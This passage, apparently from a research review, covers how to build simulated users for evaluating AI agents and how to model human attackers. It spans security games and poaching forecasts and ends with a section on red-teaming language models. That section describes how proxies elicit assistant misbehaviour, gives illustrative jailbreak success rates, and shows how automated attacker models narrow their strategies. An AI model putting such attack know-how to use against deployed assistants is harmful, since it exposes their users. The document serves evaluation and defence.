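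The researchers built three simulators. The first had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it got too annoyed. The second also saw similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a model fine-tuned on the human conversations. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in a summary of the work that the prompt-only simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, although their human examples all came from conversations with the good assistant.

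This is encouraging for learned simulators because it shows that human data can help with agents other than the one that produced it. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the language model the researchers used to judge users' feelings tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. A classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations.

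People are worse than classifiers at telling simulated users from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and picked the simulated one as real in 46% of 312 judgments, close to chance. But a simulated user can seem human and still make the agent's job too easy, so this test can't replace a comparison of outcomes.

Many developers only need to know which of two assistants is better, and a simulator can rank them correctly even if all its ratings are too high. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested how closely simulators' rankings match people's, using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators with profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for screening many assistants, but simulators could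 still misrank assistants of similar quality.

In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding test, the ranking of two agents reversed when a different model played the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, the agent built on GPT-5.5 beat the one built on Claude Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, the Opus agent won by 30.7% to 24.0%. The percentages are consistent with about 75 tasks, so the reversal depends on a handful of them and may be chance. Nobody can tell which ranking is right without a comparison to real users.

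### What these studies leave open

Nearly all the simulators in these studies were prompted or trained language models. None had a strongly structured design, such as an agenda-based simulator or a customer whose frustration rises by a set amount after each failed attempt, so the results are not evidence against such designs. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) comes closest to testing one, with simulated customers that follow fixed behaviour programs. On retail tasks, a program called "Fragment" scored 79.6 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 72.0 for the standard simulator and 92.5 for people. The other three programs scored between 62.2 and 66.6, worse than the standard simulator, so whether adding a behaviour rule helps seems to depend on the rule.

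The human baseline is also imperfect, because the participants were playing roles. One retail script in *Lost in Simulation* describes a customer with $1,131 left on a card and an order costing more than $1,160. The customer must first ask to split the payment and, if that fails, try three other options in sequence, the last of which is cancelling the whole order. A real customer would already know the problem, but a participant had to remember an invented one, while a language model had the full instructions in its prompt. Some of the failures the researchers blamed on users may therefore be failures to follow a script. If so, real customers would be easier to serve than the participants were, and the simulators' success rates would be less inflated than they seem.

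Other features of the studies could have the opposite effect. Participants had no money at stake, so they had less reason to get angry or argue. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants hadn't played their part well enough. In a check against one researcher's judgments, the model rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the researcher would have kept. If it tended to reject the most careless or difficult participants, those who remained were more cooperative than the original group.

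Only records of customers with real problems could show which effect is larger. A company that already runs an agent has such records, and could have its simulator make the same requests to the same agent, then compare the results. For an agent not yet in use, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. This would check whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold.

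## Building a simulated user

An airline can build a simulated customer in three ways. It can describe the customer in a prompt to a general-purpose language model, fine-tune a model on its records of real customers, or keep an explicit record of the simulated customer's state, such as how much patience is left, and update it after every message. Several of the better designs combine these methods.

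### Prompting a persona

The prompt usually tells the model what the user wants and how the user behaves. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions. The simplest contains a goal and some advice on playing a person, such as not giving too much detail. Another takes the first message from a real conversation and has the model write the rest. The most elaborate adds a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.

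Written descriptions of behaviour are hard to calibrate. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions about mood and manner in τ-bench's customer scripts. When a script said the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the instructions and 514 without them. The researchers call this exaggeration "directive amplification", and it makes a test's difficulty depend on which model plays the customer.

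Exaggerated language is only part of the problem. GPT-4o hardly exaggerated, yet it showed the largest change when the researchers removed the instructions, with the agent's success on retail tasks rising from 60.5% to 77.2%. The instructions probably also affected what the customer demanded or refused, which matters more to the agent's success than exaggerated language does.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-written instructions with profiles drawn from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Each profile has up to 15 commands, each describing a habit, such as repeating words for emphasis. Most commands come with examples from the person's messages that show how strong the habit is. The prompt keeps the task and the style in separate blocks.

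In a test of the profiles on 600 simulated WildChat conversations, GPT-4o judged whether each simulated user matched the original person in five respects. The match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, so the average for the other four respects rose from about 7% to 33%.

The improvement may be smaller for new conversations. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile drew partly or wholly on the conversation it was supposed to reproduce. The researchers deleted the examples that came from that conversation but kept the commands.

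They then gave random profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench. The agent's average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on airline tasks and 3.5 lower on retail tasks than with customers who had no persona. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they didn't compare the simulated customers with real ones, and some of the failures look unrealistic. One customer was supposed to cancel two reservations and leave the other passengers alone. With a terse persona, the customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Another customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times but, with a hesitant persona, agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

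Real people can be terse or hesitant without forgetting what they want. The prompt had given style the highest priority, so style sometimes overrode the task. A builder could guard against this by having software check each message against the customer's goal before it reaches the agent.

### Fine-tuning on logs

Suh and colleagues' recipe for learning a simulated user from WildChat is short:

1. A language model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted.
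2. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, trains to predict each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far.
3. At test time, the builder supplies a goal, and the trained model writes the user's messages until it ends the conversation.

They judged the simulated user by its effect on an assistant. They trained copies of the same small assistant, each against a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. Practice conversations lasted up to five exchanges, and two judge models scored them. In a study that followed, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

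| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Trained with role-play, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

This is the strongest evidence for learning a simulated user from data, because it measures how the assistants did with real people. The role-play result is also a warning, because training raised the assistant's score with its simulated partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people found it no better than before.

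The study's participants tested only the simplest kind of role-play, but Suh and colleagues compared all the versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging each reply. Against the initial assistant, simple role-play produced a win rate of 55.4%, role-play with personas 61.3% and the fine-tuned user 68.4%. Better prompting closed almost half the gap between simple role-play and the fine-tuned user. The fine-tuned user may have had an advantage, because its training data and WildBench both come from WildChat.

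Larger models helped only the fine-tuned simulated user. Moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Using a newer 32-billion-parameter model to play the personas made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' messages more accurately.

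They also paired each assistant with simulated users it had never met. A builder who can't afford a study with people can run this check:

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant trained with simple role-play | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, from later logs | 73.0 | 82.8 |

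Scores are comparable only within a row because some simulated users are easier to please. The two assistants look equally good with role-play, so a company that trained and tested with role-play would have missed the difference between them.

The logs need to resemble the intended use. Suh and colleagues found the largest benefit in creative writing and no significant benefit in maths or coding, where success depends less on the user. UserLM was trained on WildChat and did badly on τ-bench, so an airline should not expect another model trained on WildChat to play its customers well. The simulated user must also stay realistic as training changes the assistant, so Suh and colleagues suggest using short practice conversations that start partway through real ones, and retraining the simulated user along the way.

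### Training hidden states

A model that imitates a person's messages can learn their style without learning what they think. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who could express disagreement through sarcasm or with a blunt "bad idea". A model that has picked up this person's emojis and negative words may still get their opinion wrong on a new topic.

HumanLM therefore learns to describe the user's state of mind as well as to write responses. The states cover belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication (how the person makes a point). In training, the model might read a news post and write that a certain user feels empathy for the victims. A judge model compares a batch of such guesses with what the user actually wrote and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then favours the guesses with higher scores. The trained model reasons about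 these states before responding to something new.

Separate scores make it easier to learn from mistakes. If the judge gave each response only one overall score, a response with the right emotion but the wrong stance could score the same as one with the wrong emotion but the right stance, and the score wouldn't show which part to change.

HumanLM scored higher than the best alternative on all six of Wu and colleagues' datasets, by a relative average of 16.3%, but its own average was only 13.2 out of 100. On conversations with AI assistants, the dataset closest to most oversight tools, it scored 6.08 and the best alternative scored 5.83. In a study with 111 people who wrote their own replies to Reddit posts, 55.9% found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

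The states are guesses based on text, and nobody asked the original writers what they felt. The method also has no explicit rule for carrying a state from one message to the next, so a builder can't specify how quickly a customer becomes annoyed.

Another way to keep a simulated user from copying exact words is to reward it for being hard to tell from the real one. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a judge model. When people compared real and simulated chat messages, they picked the simulated one as real 57% of the time. The figure was 50% when the simulated user was trained for similarity to the real response, as in HumanLM. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so at 57% the simulated user may have learned to seem more human than people do, even though the researchers had capped the reward to discourage this.

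### Why labels from finished conversations mislead

A builder often wants to control the simulated user, for example to test how an agent handles frustration. *Controllable User Simulation* describes a common way to do this and explains why it fails. The builder collects conversations with an old agent, and a language model labels each one after reading it to the end, for example as "frustrated user booking a flight". The builder then trains a simulated user to write messages that fit the label. To test a new agent, the builder asks for a frustrated user.

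Many of the logged users were frustrated because the old agent gave unhelpful answers, so the label contains information about the old agent's later behaviour. As a result, the simulated user may become angry with a new agent even if it does everything right. The paper calls this look-ahead bias.

Its simplest example is a shop's recommendation agent that can suggest one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of cases when the agent suggests it, and item 0 in 20%. The old agent suggested each item half the time, so half the logged conversations have the label "bought". The simulation draws labels at that rate, and the simulated customer acts out whichever label it receives:

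| New agent | True success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggests item 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Always suggests item 0 | 20% | 50% |

The paper works out the first row, and the second follows in the same way. The simulation produces purchases at 0.625 times the true rate (0.5/0.8) with the good agent and 2.5 times the true rate with the bad one. The shop can't use this simulation to tell the two agents apart, although its logs contain the information needed to do so. A simulated customer that had learned to respond to the recommendation, without any label, would have bought item 1 in 80% of cases.

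The shop might try to avoid the problem by simulating only successful conversations and correcting for the difference between the agents. A second example from the paper shows why this gets harder as conversations get longer. Half the customers make request A and half make request B. The old agent satisfies every A and half the Bs, so two-thirds of its successes involve A. A stricter new agent satisfies half the As and a tenth of the Bs, so five-sixths of its successes involve A. The simulated customers still reproduce the old mix. To correct it, the shop would have to count each A conversation 1.25 times and each B conversation 0.5 times. The variance of these weights is:

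2/3 · (1.25 − 1)² + 1/3 · (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125

In a longer conversation, the shop has to multiply together one such weight for every turn. The paper proves that if each turn contributes a variance of at least η, the variance after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.125, this gives:

| Turns | Minimum variance of the weights | Value of 1,000 simulated conversations, at most |
|---|---|---|
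| 1 | 0.125 | 889 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 555 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 308 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 95 |

The last column divides 1,000 by one plus the variance, a standard approximation. After 20 turns, a few conversations with very large weights dominate the result, so the simulation provides no more information than about 95 ordinary conversations. A builder who skips the correction avoids this noise but tests the new agent on the wrong mix of customers.

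The formula applies only if the two agents differ at every turn. If they differ only in their first reply, the variance stops growing after that. The paper's claim that any new agent guarantees the explosion is therefore too strong, but agents with different styles will often differ throughout a conversation.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately made the labelling mistake to measure its effect. They treated people's dissatisfaction with the original agent as a permanent trait, so the simulated users stayed critical even when a new agent met their requirements. Agreement between the simulated ranking of agents and a ranking based on real users' reactions fell by 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was small but statistically reliable.

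The goal summaries in Suh and colleagues' recipe also come from finished conversations. A goal such as writing a blog post is mostly set before the assistant replies, so it reveals much less about the assistant than "ends up frustrated" does. But if a summary mentions asking for a shorter draft, the user may have been reacting to an assistant that wrote too much.

### Updating the state turn by turn

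*Controllable User Simulation* proposes three remedies. The builder can fix the simulated user's traits before the conversation starts, using only information that doesn't depend on the agent. The builder can also give the simulated user a state, such as a mood or current intention, that it updates at each turn from the conversation so far. Or the builder can train the simulated user on several agents with their descriptions, then give it a description of the new agent, such as its system prompt or a summary of its style.

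Evidence for a trait needs to come from outside the conversation that the model learns to reproduce. A label such as "impatient" has the same problem as "frustrated" if an annotator inferred it from how the customer treated the old agent. An airline could instead give the customer a short questionnaire or look at how they behaved with other agents.

The researchers tested the other two remedies using conversations between 13 AI assistants and people shopping for shoes. They trained the simulated users on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them on the other four. People wrote an average of 11.7 words per message to one of those four, which was extremely terse. Simulated users with labels from finished conversations averaged 25.4 words, those with an updated state averaged 14.1, and those with both an updated state and a description of the assistant averaged 11.8.

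They also measured how much the total length of users' messages varied between conversations. In conversations of six or more turns, the simulated users' variance was 7.19 times the human variance with finished-conversation labels, 1.44 times with an updated state, and 1.07 times with both the state and the description. The updated state therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and it needs no information about the agent.

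The results on WildChat were less impressive. People refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, but simulated users with an updated state did so in only 30.2%, hardly more than the 28.7% for those whose labels summarised the whole conversation. According to the paper's figures, the updated state mainly corrected the length of conversations and messages, although the paper says that it resolves such distortions.

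To test agents on difficult customers, the builder can give the simulated user fixed traits and a state that changes during the conversation. The traits include a starting mood and a rule for how events change it. Suppose a customer starts with five units of patience, loses one for each new question and two for each repeated one, and leaves at zero. This customer stays if the agent asks four new questions, but leaves if it asks two new questions and repeats both. The builder has made the customer impatient without deciding in advance whether the customer will leave.

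The researchers tried this with a low-patience profile and the four unfamiliar shopping assistants, running 500 simulated conversations per assistant. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user became frustrated:

| Assistant | Real people | Label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
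| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Distracted rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the label, all four assistants look equally bad, while the low-patience profile shows clear differences between them. The average profile also comes fairly close to real people. But the study doesn't include a comparison with real impatient people, so the 38.6% can be used to identify which assistant handles this simulated customer worst, but not to estimate how many impatient shoppers it would annoy. Similarly, the paper's mathematical guarantee rules out look-ahead bias only if the model has learned the correct rules for how moods change and how people express them.

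*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also gives simulated users an updated state, but uses the resulting conversations to train assistants. The state separates slow-changing values and background from short-lived moods and concerns. The paper describes these fields as control variables, not measurements of a real person's mind.

### Simulating how a person thinks

COGENT, the cognitive architecture of Chi and colleagues, builds in the connection between feelings and behaviour that a persona prompt lacks. It simulates people using a desktop computer and has five modules, which run in order for each action:

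1. Observation captures the screen.
2. Cognition selects what the person notices, retrieves memories and interprets the situation.
3. Control checks whether the task is finished, updates states such as frustration, and chooses whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up.
4. Action Reasoning lists possible actions and picks one.
5. Execution moves the mouse or presses the keys.

The modules share a memory, a description of the current situation and a list of traits and moods. Action Reasoning doesn't receive the original screenshot, so the simulated person can't click a button they haven't noticed. A persona prompt can include an instruction to overlook things, but it can't guarantee that the model will.

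Chi and colleagues demonstrate the design with six edits. When a report is unavailable, a simulated person with low initial frustration tries again and gets it on the second attempt, while one with high frustration tries once and then asks for help. Adding knowledge of the icons to memory reduces the search for a file manager from six clicks to one. A more careful person reviews an appointment request before sending it. Changing the image to imitate colour blindness makes the person reveal text labels before choosing between red and green items. The other two edits add a keyboard shortcut to memory and change how the cursor moves.

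Each demonstration is a single pair of runs that the researchers selected during development. They also tested five other edits to the modules across 100 recorded tasks, and three of the edits made no detectable difference. Memory retrieval and mood updates were inactive in these tests, so the results don't show whether frustration reliably affects behaviour.

On the same 100 tasks, COGENT predicted people's actions one step at a time and matched 59.8% of the 1,208 actions exactly. The same language model, prompted to act as a user, matched 53.7%. COGENT's improvement was 6.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 9.2.

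Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, since COGENT calls the language model several times for each action. In a separate test on 43 tasks, Chi and colleagues included a prompted user that generated five proposals and took a majority vote. It reproduced the order of people's actions about as well as COGENT, although COGENT came closer to people's overall mix of clicks, typing and other actions. The test that produced the 59.8% figure did not include a comparison like this.

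The weakest results concern the links between states and behaviour. In one dataset, 42 people reported states such as effort, frustration and time pressure after computer tasks. COGENT largely reproduced which states rise and fall together (the rank correlation with the human pattern was 0.86), but the strengths of these relationships were off by an average of about 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, but COGENT's estimate had the opposite sign and was not statistically significant. People who reported more effort made more decisions per unit of work. COGENT's estimate had the right sign but was not significant either.

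These estimates come from a single simulated run of 55 tasks, so they could miss a real link. But a simulated customer is useful for testing frustration only if frustration changes what the customer does, and COGENT's explicit modules have not yet been shown to produce this effect correctly.

### What to fix and what to learn

The evidence supports a mixed design for a simulated customer:

| Part | Fix or learn | Where to get it |
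|---|---|---|
| Goal, facts and limits | Fix | The test script, with software to check each message |
| What the customer can see and remember | Fix | The interface, plus experiments on memory |
| Traits | Fix before each conversation, in realistic proportions | Questionnaires or conversations with other agents |
| How events change patience or trust | Fix the form and estimate the strengths | Trials with several agents |
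| Wording and small habits | Learn | Logs from similar conversations |

Software can enforce a simulated customer's goal exactly, whereas a customer whose goal is learned from logs may stop pursuing it. Wording is better learned from logs, because no theory specifies how a hurried customer types and hand-written descriptions lead to caricature. The hardest part to model is how events affect the customer's patience. A hand-written rule can make the effect too strong or too weak, while a learned rule may hold only for the one agent in the logs.

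Most of the systems with explicit states still run on language models. COGENT's modules rely heavily on GPT-5.4, and HumanLM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. A field named "frustration" may therefore be just more text in a prompt, which the model can ignore or exaggerate as it would a persona. COGENT also starts with everything the language model learned in pretraining, so emptying its memory doesn't guarantee that it will simulate someone who has never seen an icon.

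Some simulated users need no language model, but they do much less. *Beyond States* (2026) simulates people using a search engine with a Markov model, in which the probability of each next step depends on the current step and other features of the session. The model simulates decisions to click a result or stop, but it takes every search query from a real session. The researchers reused real queries to avoid adding assumptions and keep the simulated sessions directly comparable with the real ones.

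*UXSim* (2026) compared a rule-based simulated search user with one driven by a language model. Ten graduate students rated the language model's sessions 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility and the rule-based sessions 2.1. The sessions they read included the language model's written "thoughts", which probably made it seem more human. A plausible session may also still differ from what real searchers do.

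A builder can keep the language model's fluency and control the important mechanism by putting that mechanism in ordinary code. For the customer with five units of patience, a language model would judge whether the agent had repeated a question. If so, the code would subtract two units and check whether any remained, and the language model would then write either an answer or a goodbye. Lowering the starting patience from five to three would make the customer leave sooner, whichever model writes the messages.

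The numbers still have to come from real customers. If the airline has records from only one agent, it should keep the rule simple and test a range of values. If it has records from ten, it can also train a model to update the state and compare that model with the simple rule on agents left out of the training data.

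## Modelling human attackers for red-teaming

Developers use red-team proxies for two purposes that need different predictions. To find weaknesses, they want the most damaging attempt, even if few people would think of it. To estimate how often an AI system will fail after release, they need to know which attempts people will make and how often.

Suppose a bank tests its assistant with a proxy that has learned to make it misbehave. Four kinds of attempt are possible:

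| Kind of attempt | Share of people's attempts | Share of the proxy's attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 80% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Request reworded after a refusal | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Elaborate expert attempt | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Request in a language the proxy doesn't use | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The proxy succeeds in about 18% of its attempts and people succeed in 0.83% of theirs, so the proxy overestimates the failure rate by a factor of about 22. The bank then fixes the weakness behind the elaborate attempts. The proxy's success rate falls to 0.055% and people's to 0.63%, so the proxy now underestimates the rate by a factor of about 11. Running the proxy was still worthwhile because it exposed a real weakness.

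If the bank knows how often people make each kind of attempt, it can reweight the proxy's results to match. After the fix, the reweighted rate is 0.23%. The rest of the true rate comes from the language that the proxy never used, and reweighting cannot recover it.

The bank must also decide whether to count attempts or attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a public site where people try to break through language models' protections. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. A low success rate per attempt may therefore give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

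### Attackers who usually choose well

Researchers have tested models of human attackers most thoroughly in security games. A defender has too few guards for every target, and an attacker who knows how likely each target is to have a guard chooses one to attack. The attacker gets a reward R if the target is unguarded and a penalty P, a negative number, if it is guarded. If the chance of a guard is x, the attack's expected value is:

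U = x · P + (1 − x) · R

A perfectly rational attacker always picks the target with the highest U. Quantal response assumes that attackers choose better targets more often, but not always. The probability of attacking target t is:

q(t) = e^(λ·U(t)) / (sum of e^(λ·U) over all targets)

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) explains that the attacker chooses at random when λ = 0, and that the predicted choice approaches the best one as λ rises. With two targets, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula with λ as the consistency parameter.

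Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, keeps this choice rule but replaces the expected value with a weighted sum:

Û = w₁ · x + w₂ · R + w₃ · P

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Suppose target A has a 50% chance of a guard and a reward of 8, target B has a 20% chance and a reward of 3, and the penalty is −3 for both. A's expected value is 2.5 and B's is 1.8.

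| Model | Chance of attacking A |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 100% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 63% |
| SUQR | 25% |

SUQR favours B because its weights make guards a much stronger deterrent than they would be in an expected-value calculation. The weights came from 33 people playing ten games. On 100 new sets of rewards and penalties, SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for quantal response.

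The choice of model also affected how well the defender did. An earlier defence based on plain quantal response had done worse than MATCH, a method that doesn't model human errors but limits the defender's losses when the attacker makes one. Nguyen and colleagues instead used SUQR, which changes one part of the quantal response model, and their defence did significantly better than MATCH on 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse on one.

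SUQR's advantage shrank when conditions changed, though the form of the model carried over better than its weights did. Against 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, SUQR with the old weights won on six sets and lost on three. In a game with 24 targets instead of eight, the old weights won on eight sets and lost on three. After the researchers re-estimated the weights for the larger game, SUQR won on 11 sets and lost on one.

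Using one set of weights for all attackers can also hide differences between them. In a game about opportunistic crime, *Know Your Adversary* found that players fell into several groups with distinct behaviour. A defender who plans for the average of a cautious group and a reckless one may be badly prepared for both.

### Forecasting where poachers will strike

Poaching provides a test outside the laboratory. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, used 12 years of rangers' records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into squares of one square kilometre. Rangers often miss well-hidden snares, so the CAPTURE model has two layers:

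P(rangers find signs) = P(poachers attack) × P(rangers find signs, given an attack)

The first layer puts a weighted sum of features through the sigmoid function. The features include animal density, slope, distance to roads, patrols, and whether poachers attacked the square in the previous period. The second layer uses patrols and terrain to predict detection.

Given a random pair of squares, one where rangers found signs of poaching and one where they found none, CAPTURE ranked the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 57% for SUQR and 50% for guessing. This measures how well a model predicts what rangers find, but a patrol planner also needs to know where poachers will go.

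Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) tested that directly in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*. Their INTERCEPT system takes a majority vote among five decision trees. It includes no theory of how poachers choose, although two of the trees use proximity to predicted hot spots as an input. In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares where rangers found an attack, and recall is the share of known attacks that the model flagged.

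| Forecast | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every square | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's patrols | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The third row is the fairer comparison, because a forecast can't use data from patrols that haven't happened yet. The 2015 figures may overstate INTERCEPT's performance, since Kar and colleagues compared its possible voting rules on the same test data.

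Part of CAPTURE's trouble was identifiability, because different combinations of attack and detection rates can produce the same patrol records. Rangers will find signs in 9% of squares if poachers attack 90% of squares and rangers detect 10% of attacks, or if poachers attack 10% and rangers detect 90%. Features and repeated patrols can help separate the two explanations, but the records were sparse and noisy. CAPTURE sometimes gave 80% of squares an attack probability of nearly 100%, and its detection layer accounted for the few recorded signs with low detection probabilities.

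Its estimates of deterrence were also unstable. For one kind of poaching, the weight on patrols went from −1.78 in 2013 to −17.39 in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a change in how strongly patrols affected poachers, but it could also mean that the data barely determined the weight.

Decision trees can also represent combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as a square that attracts poachers only if it is both near a road and rarely patrolled. INTERCEPT was also easy to read, so a wildlife expert could check its rules before rangers used them. Two other general-purpose models learned from data did poorly. Logistic regression predicted no attacks, and a support vector machine had a precision of only 12% in 2015.

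### Adding theory back

Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, built a hybrid. A larger collection of decision trees makes the first forecast for the whole park. A structured model, which includes hidden attacks, imperfect detection and the influence of neighbouring squares, then revises it in places with enough data. These are continually patrolled squares in the 15% of local areas where rangers found the most per kilometre. The results for 2016 were:

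| Forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag squares with any attack in the training data | 45% | 75% |
| INTERCEPT | 40% | 66% |
| Larger collection of trees | 76% | 62% |
| Hybrid | 74% | 66% |
| Hybrid with one structured model for the whole park | 19% | 46% |

The rule in the first row can be applied by hand with a map, and it beat INTERCEPT on both measures, so a builder should always include such a rule in the comparison. The hybrid was only slightly better than the trees alone, and it did badly when it had to use one set of behavioural weights for the whole park.

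In the lottery studies, theory helped most when data were narrow or scarce, but here the structured model needed more data than the trees. It had to infer attacks that nobody saw, and a theory reduces the data a model needs only if it leaves less to estimate.

Later work kept some structure but used it to model the rangers' records rather than the poachers' decisions. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) treats a snare as proof of an attack, but a short patrol that finds nothing as only weak evidence that there was none. Its system trains several models, each with a different minimum patrol length for "no poaching" records, and combines the results. This assumption about patrol records is much easier to defend than a formula for what poachers want.

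### What the field tests found

In INTERCEPT's first field test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas. They made 25 observations of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month. The observations included a poached elephant and a cache of ten antelope snares, which was counted once. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, and Xu and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

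Gholami and colleagues ran a better test over five months in 27 areas, without telling rangers which ones the hybrid had rated high-risk. Rangers made 15 snare observations over 130 kilometres walked in high-risk areas and four over 322 kilometres elsewhere. The rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas. The paper's figure of twelve seems to come from dividing rounded numbers. All 15 observations were in two of the five high-risk areas, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

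Xu and colleagues tested forecasts in two more parks, Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, again without telling rangers the predicted risks. Adding together the two trials in each park gives:

| Park and predicted risk | Patrolled squares with poaching | Squares with poaching per 100 km patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 43% | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 22% | 10.4 |
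| Murchison Falls, low | 13% | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 33% | 12.0 |
| Srepok, medium | 11% | 3.9 |
| Srepok, low | 0% | 0 |

The paper compares the share of squares at each risk level where rangers found snares, and this measure favours the forecasts in both parks. But in Murchison Falls, rangers patrolled high-risk squares more heavily, and they find more snares on longer patrols. Per kilometre patrolled, they found slightly more snares in medium-risk squares than in high-risk ones. The results from Srepok are stronger evidence because rangers there covered similar distances at each risk level.

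These tests show that the forecasts can direct rangers to snares, but poachers may respond to the new patrols. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) and *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) both found that more patrols in an area reduced later poaching there and increased it nearby. A forecast based on old patrols therefore becomes less accurate as rangers act on it, which is another case of policy shift. Rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares, so deterring poachers may matter more than collecting snares.

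A flexible model can use past patrols as an input, as earlier models did, but the records it learns from may contain few examples of the new patrol pattern. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a newer generative model of poachers to plan patrols and reports good results on synthetic and real data. Tests on either kind of data can't fully replace a trial in which rangers change their patrols and measure what poachers do next.

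### Language models that play attackers

Mulla and colleagues credit *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* as pioneering, and its approach has since developed in two directions. Some developers train the attacking model to succeed, usually with reinforcement learning. Others guide it with personas or a taxonomy of harms and attack styles.

Training an attacking model to succeed tends to narrow its range of attacks. Suppose the model starts by using two techniques equally often, one that works 30% of the time and one that works 20%. Under the formula for optimising against a reward model, an optimisation pressure of 30 multiplies the odds of the better technique by e^(30 × 0.1), or about 20, so the model then uses it 95% of the time. Human attackers would be unlikely to favour the better technique so heavily, since most don't know the success rates.

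*AutoPI* (2026) collects examples of this narrowing. One automated system tends to repeat a single kind of attack. When OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, against only one defender, its variety collapsed and it kept to a few similar strategies. OpenAI now requires its red-teaming model to avoid such a collapse, and Google DeepMind rewards its own for using fundamentally different techniques instead of new wordings. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks, so success and variety don't always conflict.

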